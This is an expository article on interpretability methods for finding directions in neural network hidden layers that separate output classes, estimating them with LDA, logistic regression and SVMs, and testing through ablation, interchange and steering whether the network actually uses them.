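# Class-Separating Directions in Neural Network Hidden Layers: How to Find Them and Test Whether the Network Uses Them

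## What it means for a network to use a direction

A class-separating direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activations along which inputs of different output classes have clearly different values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for these directions because they can reduce hundreds of numbers to one that a person can plot. Such directions are easy to find, but one can separate the classes almost perfectly without affecting the output. Testing whether a direction has an effect requires a separate experiment from the one that finds it.

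### Activations, directions and probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a small image classifier that serves as an example here. It has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. The last layer gives one score for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The layers between the image and the scores are hidden layers. For each image, a hidden layer with $d$ units produces a list of $d$ numbers, called the image's *activation vector* $h$. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a thousand images give a cloud of a thousand points.

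A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in that space, a list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to one. An input's *coordinate* along it is the dot product $v \cdot h$, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With three units, $h = (2, 0, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the coordinate is 1.2. If images of 3s have coordinates near 1 and images of 8s have coordinates near 5, then $v$ separates those two classes. A direction may lie along the axis of a single unit, but it usually mixes many units.

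A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. At hidden layer $k$, Alain and Bengio's probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ belong only to the probe and softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network without disturbing it. With only two classes, the probe needs one weight vector $w$, and dividing $w$ by its length gives the probe's direction. Other methods give other directions for the same two classes. For instance, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the direction from a logistic regression with the difference-of-means direction, which is the vector from one class's average activation to the other's.

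A class is *decodable* from a layer if a probe predicts it well on new inputs, but this doesn't show that the network uses the direction the probe found. A later layer *reads* a direction if its weights make its activations change with the coordinate along that direction. The network *uses* the direction if its output on ordinary inputs depends on that reading.

### Two units that both equal the class

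A direction can separate the classes without the network using it, even in a network with only two hidden units. Let the class $y$ be 0 or 1, and let both units equal it, so that $h = (y, y)$. Let the output be $0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2$. Each unit separates the classes perfectly, but the output depends only on unit 2.

A probe that computes $a h_1 + (1-a) h_2$ gives $y$ exactly for every choice of $a$. Its accuracy is perfect whether it uses only the unit that has no effect on the output ($a = 1$) or only the unit that drives the output ($a = 0$). A penalty on large weights would split the weight equally between the two. The probe a researcher gets depends on the fitting procedure and, in a real layer, on small differences in noise between the units. It doesn't depend on the units' outgoing weights, because the fit doesn't use them.

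*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly larger example, in which probes recover an intermediate sum that the network doesn't use. The network takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds $i + j$, another holds $k$, and a third holds $i + j + k$. The output weights on these units are 0, 0 and 1, so only the third affects the output. Probes still recover $i + j$ and $k$ without error, so it would be easy to conclude wrongly that the network gets its answer by first adding $i$ and $j$ and then adding $k$.

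Those weights were set by hand. In trained networks, the same situation may arise from what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, calls "leftover" information, meaning information that remains from earlier processing and that later computation never accesses.

### Three ways to change a coordinate

Researchers can tell the two units apart by changing the activations along a direction, running the rest of the network, and looking at the output. Three kinds of this intervention recur in the literature.

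*Ablation* removes the activation's component along the direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, writes it as

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v .$$

*Interchange* gives one input (the base) the coordinate that another input (the source) has. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v .$$

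In the digit classifier, the base might be an image of a 3 and the source an image of an 8. This version changes a single coordinate, while Geiger and colleagues' earlier version replaces the whole activation vector at a chosen location.

*Steering* adds a chosen multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The researcher chooses the size of $\alpha$. One option is a shift that changes the probe's prediction by a desired amount $\delta$. For a single weight vector $w$, this shift is $\delta\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2$. Emneby and colleagues do the equivalent for a probe with several outputs.

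All three change the activation's component along $v$ and leave the orthogonal components unchanged. One sets the coordinate along $v$ to zero, one sets it to a value that some real input produced, and one adds a shift without fixing the final value.

In the two-unit network, ablation, interchange, and steering along unit 1 all leave the output unchanged. Along unit 2, ablation makes the output 0 for both classes, interchange changes it to the source's class, and steering adds $\alpha$ to it. Interchange along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, also produces the source's class, although half of the change is in unit 1, which has no outgoing weight. So a direction can pass the test and still contain a part that has no effect on later layers.

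Emneby and colleagues define a direction's *causal operativity* as the average absolute change in output after an interchange, taken over many pairs of inputs. They call a direction *causally inert* if this average is near zero. *Intervention faithfulness* is stricter, because it requires the output to change to match the swapped-in value. If swapping an 8's coordinate into a 3 produced a 5, the interchange would have an effect, but not a faithful one. A direction can separate classes well without having either property. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related distinction between classes that a linear classifier can separate and concepts with a consistent direction suited to manipulation.

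### Four claims that travel together

A report that "the network represents the class along this direction" may assert any of the following:

1. The class is decodable from the layer.
2. Training put the class information there.
3. Later layers read the direction.
4. The network cannot do the task without it.

Each needs its own evidence.

Probe accuracy on new inputs directly supports only the claim that the class is decodable. For the output class, this is a weak claim. If a classifier is accurate and all its signals pass through a given layer, that layer must contain information about the class in some form, since, as Alain and Bengio point out, later layers never add information. Just before the output, the class is close to linearly decodable by construction, because the output layer is a linear classifier. Nothing in the training objective requires linear separability in earlier layers,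 and Alain and Bengio describe any that appears there as a by-product. In the philosophical literature, *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between a state carrying information and the system being able to exploit that information, and treats probing as a simple test of both. That seems right, since a successful linear probe shows that a very simple decoder could extract the class, but it does not show that any layer in the network does so.

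The claim about training can be tested by comparing the trained network with the same architecture at random weights. Alain and Bengio probed their digit classifier before training, and test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. An accurate probe on a trained network is therefore weak evidence for the claim until it is compared with a probe on the untrained one. A trained network can also encode information that its task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with control datasets. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that every example in such a dataset has the same value of some linguistic property, so the property can't help with the task. Probes recovered the property from networks trained on these datasets about as well as from networks trained on the ordinary data.

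The claim that later layers use the direction is causal, and no probe score tests it directly. Belinkov explains that the researcher trains the network once, uses it only to generate activations, and then fits the probe to those activations without using the network's own predictions. Evidence has to come from what happens after the layer, either from the weights that act on the direction or from an interchange or steering experiment.

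A claim of necessity can mean that the network needs a particular direction or that it needs the information the direction carries. Jiang separates the two with the same two-copy layer, $h = (y, y)$. Suppose the probe finds the first copy and the researcher ablates it. Accuracy collapses if the output depends on the first copy and is unchanged if it depends on the second, but the class is still available in the second copy either way. The class also remained available in Jiang's trained networks, where a probe refitted after the ablation recovered its accuracy in every case he checked. Ablating one direction therefore tests whether the network's performance depends on that direction. To test whether the network needs the information, a researcher has to remove it from the layer and then check whether the network can still do the task.

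*Amnesic Probing* (2020) built a procedure around that kind of removal, originally for properties such as part of speech in language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks it into four checks:

- whether the model contains the information;
- whether it does worse once the information is gone;
- whether the loss exceeds the loss from removing the same amount of random information;
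- whether putting the information back restores performance.

The second check could come out either way for a property like part of speech. But if the property is the output class itself, and the network has no path around the layer, removing every trace of the class must hurt performance. That result would leave open whether the network depends on this particular direction or on the class being linearly readable.

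A network can also use a direction without needing it. If the two units still both equal $y$ but the network answers 1 whenever $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5, ablating either unit changes no answer, because the other is enough to exceed the threshold. But an interchange on either unit alone flips the answer when the base is of class 0 and the source is of class 1. Someone who ran only the ablation would wrongly conclude that the output layer ignores both units.

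### From irises to hidden layers

The search for separating directions is much older than neural networks. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best distinguished iris species, meaning the one that made the difference between species' averages largest relative to the spread within a species. Fisher (1938) described this discriminant function as separating chosen classes better than any other linear function, and mentioned that it could also be used to separate the two sexes, or plants with more and less desirable progeny. The aim in all these cases was only to separate the classes. No later process in the plant takes petal width as input to determine the species, so the question of use did not arise.

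The question of whether a network uses a direction arose once researchers applied classifiers, called probes, to the inside of a machine that makes decisions. Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio then put a probe at every layer of image classifiers and trained it to predict the network's own output classes, the setting that matters here. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a fault in a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, even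 though its weights were not zero.

A linear probe can be a sound measuring tool without revealing which features a network relies on. Belinkov found that early work had largely assumed probes do reveal those features, and the first intervention studies he reviews reached different conclusions about this. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's activations using a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural. The model got better at examples that tested subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* removed properties instead, and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it would cause a large loss in performance. The two results are compatible, because probes can find features the model uses without always doing so. A probe score therefore cannot replace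 an intervention.

By 2025 it was standard to caution that a network may not use the information a probe can decode from it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that probes detect correlations, not causal variables, and that researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses for causal tests. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between available information and causal use well established. However, Emneby and colleagues observe that researchers still sometimes treat decoding accuracy as evidence, if not proof, that a network represents a variable. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe can easily fit a spurious correlation because it has so many units to draw on, and they list as an open question how to constrain its weights so that it generalises.

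## Fitting a direction that separates the classes

Researchers must fit a direction before they can intervene on it. The direction they get depends on where the activations come from, which labels sort them into classes, and what the estimator optimises.

### Layer and position

The right layer depends on the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, note that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. For the output class, the best probe score tends to come from the last hidden layer, where good separation is expected. An earlier layer is usually more informative, because several layers still have to process what it contains. When the best of many layers is chosen using the same test inputs, its score is also partly luck, so the final score should come from inputs that were not used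 to choose the layer.

Most networks also have several positions within a layer. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In models that generate text, each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so it can't contain information about a question that comes later. Researchers often use the last token's vector because the model predicts the next token from that position.

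A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid of positions produces 25,088 numbers per image. Treating them as one long vector preserves the location of each pattern but requires fitting far more weights than averaging each channel over the grid, which leaves 512 numbers and loses the location. Because the dot product is linear, the averaged vector's coordinate along the fitted direction is the average of the coordinates at the 49 positions. A later intervention should act on the same positions used in the fit.

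The direction also depends on the choice of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of training prompt for steering Llama 2-7B-Chat. Different types gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, although these steered the model about equally well.

### True labels or the network's predictions

Researchers can label each input with its true class or with the class the network predicts. These labels differ only on misclassified inputs, so few differ if the network is accurate. The choice still determines whether the direction is fitted to separate real 3s from real 8s or images the network classifies as 3 from images it classifies as 8.

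When the question is whether the network uses a direction, the network's predictions are a better target for the probe than the true classes. If all signals pass through the layer, the activation vector determines the network's answer, so a probe that mispredicts that answer must have the wrong form or a poor fit. A probe that mispredicts the true class might instead fail because the layer doesn't contain the information.

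Misclassified inputs also provide an easy check on a direction. Suppose the network classifies some images of 8s as 3s. If these images lie among the 3s along the direction, the coordinate follows the network's output, as it should if the output depends on it. If they lie among the 8s, the layer still contains information about the correct class, and the output must depend on something else as well. This check shows only a correlation, but the second result is a good reason to try other directions.

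The check needs enough errors. A digit classifier with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images, an average of about two for each of the 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. It may make none on the training images. Harder or noisier images produce more errors, but they are less like the network's usual inputs. Some analyses drop misclassified inputs to get cleaner classes, which removes the only inputs on which the true and predicted labels differ.

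A linear regression can predict the difference between the network's scores for 8 and for 3 from the activations. This difference is a finer target than either label because it distinguishes confident answers from close ones.

### Difference of means and LDA

The simplest estimator subtracts one class's average activation from the other's:

$$\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

The unit vector along $\Delta$ separates the projected class averages more than any other unit vector does. The estimator does not account for each class's spread around its average.

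Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the spread into account. It maximises Fisher's ratio,

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance around the class average, and its other entries hold the covariances between pairs of units. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \Delta$, so

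$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta .$$

*GO-LDA* (Liu, Cai and Niranjan, 2023) gives this solution for two classes. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors than this $w$ with the right threshold.

An example with two units shows how much the covariance can matter. Let the classes be equally common and Gaussian, with averages $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so that $\Delta = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both units have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. When unit 1 is above its class average, unit 2 usually is too. Then

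$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction is about 42 degrees from the mean difference.

The difference-of-means direction uses only unit 1. Each class average is one standard deviation from the midpoint, so 15.9% of inputs fall on the wrong side. The LDA coordinate is $h_1 - 0.9h_2$. The class averages are still 2 apart, because unit 2 has the same average in both classes. But the variance within each class falls from 1 to

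$$1 + 0.81 - 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19 ,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.44. Each average is now 2.29 standard deviations from the midpoint, and the error is 1.1%.

Unit 2 on its own carries no information about the class. It helps separate the classes because its noise predicts most of the noise in unit 1, and subtracting $0.9h_2$ cancels that part. Someone who read the LDA weights as a list of the units that respond to the class would wrongly include unit 2.

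### More classes, and fewer samples than units

With $K$ classes, LDA compares the spread of the class averages, $S_B$, with the spread inside the classes, $S_W$. The directions solve a generalised eigenproblem,

$$S_B\, w = \lambda\, S_W\, w ,$$

and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the value of Fisher's ratio along $w$. Measured from their common centre, $K$ averages span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so there are at most $K-1$ useful directions. For ten digits there are nine.

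Liu and colleagues point out that, of those nine directions, the ones after the leading eigenvector are generally not perpendicular to each other and don't individually maximise Fisher's ratio. They propose an alternative that chooses each new direction as the best separator among those perpendicular to all earlier ones, and it can find more than $K-1$ directions. In standard LDA, ablating one eigenvector can change the coordinates along the others, so a researcher who wants to treat the directions separately has to allow for the overlap. If the question is only about 3s and 8s, a two-class fit is simpler, and the leading direction for all ten digits may separate that pair poorly.

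A bigger practical problem is having too few samples. With $n$ inputs in $K$ classes, the estimated within-class covariance matrix has rank at most $n - K$. For 500 images of 3s and 8s and a layer with 4,096 units, the rank is at most 498, which leaves at least 3,598 perpendicular directions along which the sampled images don't vary within either class. The matrix therefore has no inverse. If the class averages differ along one of these directions, Fisher's ratio is infinite there, but new images will vary along it. Having slightly more samples than units doesn't fix this, because the smallest variances are still underestimated and the inverse gives those directions the most weight.

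Shrinkage replaces the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a mixture,

$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\, s\, I ,$$

where $s$ is the average variance of the units, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. No direction then has a variance below $\gamma s$. Researchers usually choose $\gamma$ by how well the classifier does on held-out inputs. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the LDA direction turns into the difference of means. In the two-unit example, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives $(1, -0.45)$, which is 24 degrees from the mean difference and has an error of 5.5%. Shrinkage only does harm there because the example assumes the exact covariance. With 500 images and 4,096 units, some shrinkage is hard to avoid.

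Liu and colleagues list other remedies, including running principal component analysis (PCA) before LDA. PCA keeps only the directions of greatest overall variance and ignores the labels, so it can discard information that separates the classes. Keeping only the top component in the two-unit example raises the error to 26%, worse than using unit 1 alone. Liu and colleagues also warn that LDA can be unreliable when a class consists of several clusters, because it works by separating class averages. Crossed and uncrossed 7s might form such clusters.

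### Logistic regression and the support vector machine

Logistic regression models the probability of a class given the activations and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. With labels $t_i = \pm 1$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The second term is an optional penalty on large weights. Inputs far on the correct side of the boundary contribute almost nothing to the loss, so those near the boundary or on the wrong side have the most influence on the direction.

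A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest input. When a line can separate the classes perfectly, it minimises $\lVert w \rVert^2$ subject to

$$t_i (w \cdot h_i + b) \geq 1 \quad \text{for every input } i ,$$

and the margin is $1/\lVert w \rVert$. When the classes overlap, the usual version replaces the constraint with a hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - t_i(w \cdot h_i + b))$, and keeps the penalty on $\lVert w \rVert^2$. Inputs well outside the margin then have no influence on the direction at all. According to Pahde and colleagues, linear SVMs are the most common way to fit *concept activation vectors*. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) defines these as the weights of a linear classifier that separates one concept's activations from another's at a given layer.

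Under some conditions these estimators agree:

- Difference of means and LDA give the same direction if the noise has equal variance in every direction. More generally, they agree whenever $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.
- Least-squares regression on two-class labels gives the LDA direction, provided the covariance matrix has an inverse.
- If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds of the class are exactly linear in $h$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Logistic regression and LDA then converge on the same direction as the sample grows.
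- On perfectly separable data, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because scaling up any separating $w$ lowers the loss. Gradient descent slowly turns the direction towards the SVM's.
- Under a very heavy penalty, logistic regression turns towards the difference of means. So does an SVM if the classes are the same size.

On separable data, the direction from an unpenalised logistic regression depends on when the fitting stops. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) compared the margins of classifiers fitted to mouse cortex recordings from different days. They fixed the number of fitting steps because a classifier's margin grows with more steps even if the recordings stay the same. Network probes need the same care, since two probes with identical accuracy may have different directions only because one was fitted for longer or with a heavier penalty.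 Intervening along the two directions may then have different effects.

### Reading a class and writing it

In the two-unit example, the vector that best predicts the class is $(1, -0.9)$, but changing the class changes the average activation along $(1, 0)$. It helps to call them a *reading vector* and a *writing vector*. If $y = \pm 1$ is the class and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the activations are

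$$h = a\,y + \varepsilon, \qquad a = (1, 0),$$

where $a$ is the writing vector. A reading vector $w$ turns $h$ back into an estimate of $y$.

The vectors differ because a good reading vector must both respond to the class and ignore the noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this with recordings of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, recovers the signal perfectly, although the second channel contains none of it. In another of their examples, LDA gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, so a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

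The same confusion can spoil an intervention. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the LDA coordinate $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ by 2, the gap between the class averages. The smallest shift that does this is $(1.10, -0.99)$, which lies along $w$. It moves unit 2 by a full standard deviation, although that unit has the same average in both classes, and moves unit 1 by only about half the difference between its class averages. Adding $\Delta = (2, 0)$ raises the LDA coordinate by the same amount and matches the difference between the class averages in both units.

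Haufe and colleagues show how to get from reading weights to a writing vector, which they call going from a filter to a pattern. For a single direction,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_h\, w},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the activations over all inputs, with both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing one unit on the coordinate $w \cdot h$. In the example, the difference between classes adds 1 to the variance of unit 1, so

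$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.19 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by $w^\top \Sigma_h w = 1.19$ gives $(1, 0)$, the writing vector. For two-class LDA, the transform always returns the direction of the mean difference, so a researcher with labelled activations can subtract one class's average from the other's instead. The transform is more useful for weights from other classifiers. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for instance, applies it to SVM weights.

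Haufe and colleagues tested the transform on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Each dataset mixed a weak class signal with a much stronger distractor and correlated noise. The transformed weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights correlated with it at 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. All three sets of raw weights were large in one region with no class signal. They were also so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Similar probe weights from repeated fits therefore don't show that the heavily weighted units respond to the class.

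Even after the transform, the writing vector will include the effect of any other property of the inputs that varies with the class. For example, if 8s in the sample have thicker strokes than 3s, the mean difference will partly be a direction for stroke thickness. Haufe and colleagues also stress that the pattern is only as good as the probe's predictions, so the weights of an inaccurate probe aren't worth transforming.

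### Evidence from image networks

Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. Their *pattern-based* vector comes from predicting each unit's activation from the concept label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. With a two-valued label, the pattern-based vector reduces to the difference of means. To test whether it is more accurate than a classifier's vector, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and used the change in activations within each pair as the true direction.

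In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern-based vector aligned better with the true direction than the SVM weights did at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is the same trade-off as in the two-unit example. Rescaling the units before the fit brought the SVM vector closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based vector was always closer.

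The error can also lead to wrong conclusions about what the network uses. TCAV, a common sensitivity test, computes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier whose output doesn't depend on the concept. The pattern-based vector correctly gave a sensitivity of zero. With the SVM vector, the result depended on the angle of the noise, so the test could show a positive or negative influence that didn't exist.

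They also retrained networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp, penalizing sensitivity along the fitted direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of an attribution score (an estimate of how much each image region contributes to the output) fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-based vector, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with the four classifier-based vectors. The advantage was less consistent in other networks. In ResNet18, the share barely changed with any vector, and on one dataset, retraining with the logistic regression vector gave better accuracy than retraining with the pattern-based vector.

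These results support using the difference of means to describe or imitate a concept's effect on activations. They don't show that later layers use this direction, because the true direction in these experiments is the change that the image causes in the layer, and later layers may respond to only part of that change. For detecting whether a concept is present, Pahde and colleagues suggest that classifier weights may be the better choice.

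### Separate vectors in a language model

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that measuring a concept and changing it take separate vectors even without any noise to cancel. They studied the last step of a language model, which turns a vector $\lambda$ for the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Each word $y$ has its own output vector $\gamma(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

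$$\lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If the differences for "woman"/"man" and all similar pairs point the same way, that shared direction is a reading vector for gender. Park and colleagues prove that this vector predicts the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

To change only gender, a researcher has to add a vector whose dot product is positive with the gender reading vector and zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Suppose the reading vectors are $(1, 0)$ for gender and $(1, 1)$ for language. Adding $(1, 0)$ would change both. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender log-odds by the same amount but leaves the language log-odds unchanged, so $(1, -1)$ is the writing vector for gender. It lies at 45 degrees to the gender reading vector. The two vectors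 differ here because the reading vectors for gender and language are not orthogonal, whereas in the noise example they differed because activations were correlated.

Park and colleagues estimate the writing vector by multiplying the reading vector by the inverse covariance of the output vectors $\gamma$ across the vocabulary. This is easy to confuse with Haufe and colleagues' transform, which multiplies by the covariance of the activations without inverting it. The two covariances describe different sets of vectors, so one can't replace the other.

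They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, differences between matched words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words. The French–Spanish reading vector separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the gender reading vector didn't. Adding the gender writing vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". After the phrase "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of that vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

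The theory also shows that angles between directions can be partly arbitrary. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it can't determine which version is right, even though the angles differ between versions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly distinguishes evidence that requires a rule for measuring angles, such as a cosine, from evidence that doesn't, such as a difference in means. Even the 42-degree angle in the two-unit example depends on the choice of axes. Rescaling the activations so that the noise is equal in every direction would reduce the angle to zero without changing LDA's 1.1% error.

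Park and colleagues propose a rule for measuring angles under which independent concepts are perpendicular, and report that most of their concepts are nearly so. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, objects that this perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The objection weakens the evidence for their rule, but not the theorems about measuring and intervening. Park and colleagues also don't address intermediate layers, which is a more important limit for hidden-layer work. Later layers can respond nonlinearly to a direction in an intermediate layer, so no single set of output vectors determines the reading direction.

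### LDA as a description

A fitted direction can be useful whether or not the network uses it. Heras and de Polavieja (2020), in *Supervised dimensionality reduction by a Linear Discriminant Analysis on pre-trained CNN features*, used LDA to make maps in which similar classes lie close together. They took six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fitted LDA to the activations at various layers of each. The fit rescales the space so that one unit of distance is one standard deviation within a class.

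In one test, a random half of the images of each MNIST digit were given a new label, so an image of a 2 could be labeled either 2 or 12. LDA placed the averages of the two classes for each digit closer together than the averages of any two different digits. It did the same when fitted to raw pixels, so this result doesn't require a network. Using the network did reduce the overlap between same-digit and different-digit distances for individual images, compared with using pixels.

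In the other test, they classified photographs of butterflies from 38 subspecies. With the best combination of network and layer, LDA reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for a network that other researchers had trained on these butterflies. The comparison makes LDA look somewhat better than it is, because Heras and de Polavieja had few images and used the test set to help choose the network and layer.

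The maps show that the activations contain enough information to tell the subspecies apart and to place look-alikes near each other. They don't test whether any network uses these directions, which doesn't matter for making a map. The networks had learned to sort ImageNet's categories, not butterfly subspecies, and Heras and de Polavieja never changed an activation to see what happened to the output.

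| Estimator | Assumptions and requirements | Suitable purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, $\Delta$ | The class average is a fair summary of each class; no other property varies with the class | Describing how activations change with the class; a first choice for steering |
| LDA, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ | Similar covariance in every class; many more samples than units | Reading the class when noise is correlated; maps of several classes |
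| LDA with shrinkage, $\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\Delta$ | As for LDA, but works with few samples; needs held-out data to choose $\gamma$ | Reading the class in wide layers |
| Logistic regression | Log-odds roughly linear in the activations; needs a penalty or a fixed stopping rule if the classes are separable | Estimating class probabilities; testing whether a class is decodable |
| Linear SVM | A linear boundary; the result depends on inputs near it and on the penalty | Detecting whether a class or concept is present |
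| Covariance times weights, $\Sigma_h w$ | An accurate linear probe; enough data to estimate the covariance | Turning a probe's reading vector into a writing vector |
| Park and colleagues' pair of vectors | Access to the output vectors; matched word pairs; the last layer of a language model | Measuring a concept with one vector and changing it with the other |

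## Ruling out separation that comes free

A direction can separate the classes well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. With enough units, a linear classifier can fit any labels. The inputs may already be separable, random weights can make them more separable, and a flexible probe can produce part of the separation itself. Each of these possibilities has its own control, and most of the controls require little more than refitting the probe.

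### More units than samples

Suppose coin tosses decide which of two classes each input belongs to. A linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly if there are few enough inputs. Cover's theorem gives the exact probability for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin:

$$P(N,d) = 2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k} .$$

The points must be in *general position*, meaning that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

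Gherardi (2021), in *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data*, gives a short proof. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labellings that some boundary can produce, and add one more point. For some labellings of the old points, every boundary that produces them puts the new point on the same side, so each of these gives one new labelling. For the others, some boundary passes exactly through the new point, and a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so each gives two. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less to vary in, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings of this kind. Therefore

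$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1) ,$$

and solving this and dividing by the $2^N$ possible labellings gives the formula.

The formula also gives the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin tosses. If $N \leq d$, the probability is one. If $N = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, and getting at most $d-1$ heads is as likely as getting at least $d$, so the probability is one half.

In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear classifier can therefore separate 4,000 samples under any labelling. At 8,192 samples it can still fit half of all labellings, and at 10,000 the probability that it can fit a random labelling is below one in $10^{70}$. An intercept in the probe counts as one extra dimension. A plot in which LDA cleanly separates the same 4,000 activation vectors it was fitted to is thus no evidence that the layer encodes the classes, although such plots look convincing.

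The basic control is to test the direction on held-out data. If the labels are random, a direction that perfectly separates the inputs it was fitted to will be right about half the time on new ones. The other control is to shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer and penalty. The shuffled fit's accuracy on its training inputs shows how much separation comes from dimension alone. Its accuracy on held-out inputs should be at chance. If it isn't, test data has leaked into the analysis, for example because the best layer was chosen by its test score. Shuffling won't reveal near-copies of an image on both sides of the split, because the copies get unrelated labels, so the researcher has to keep copies together when making the split.

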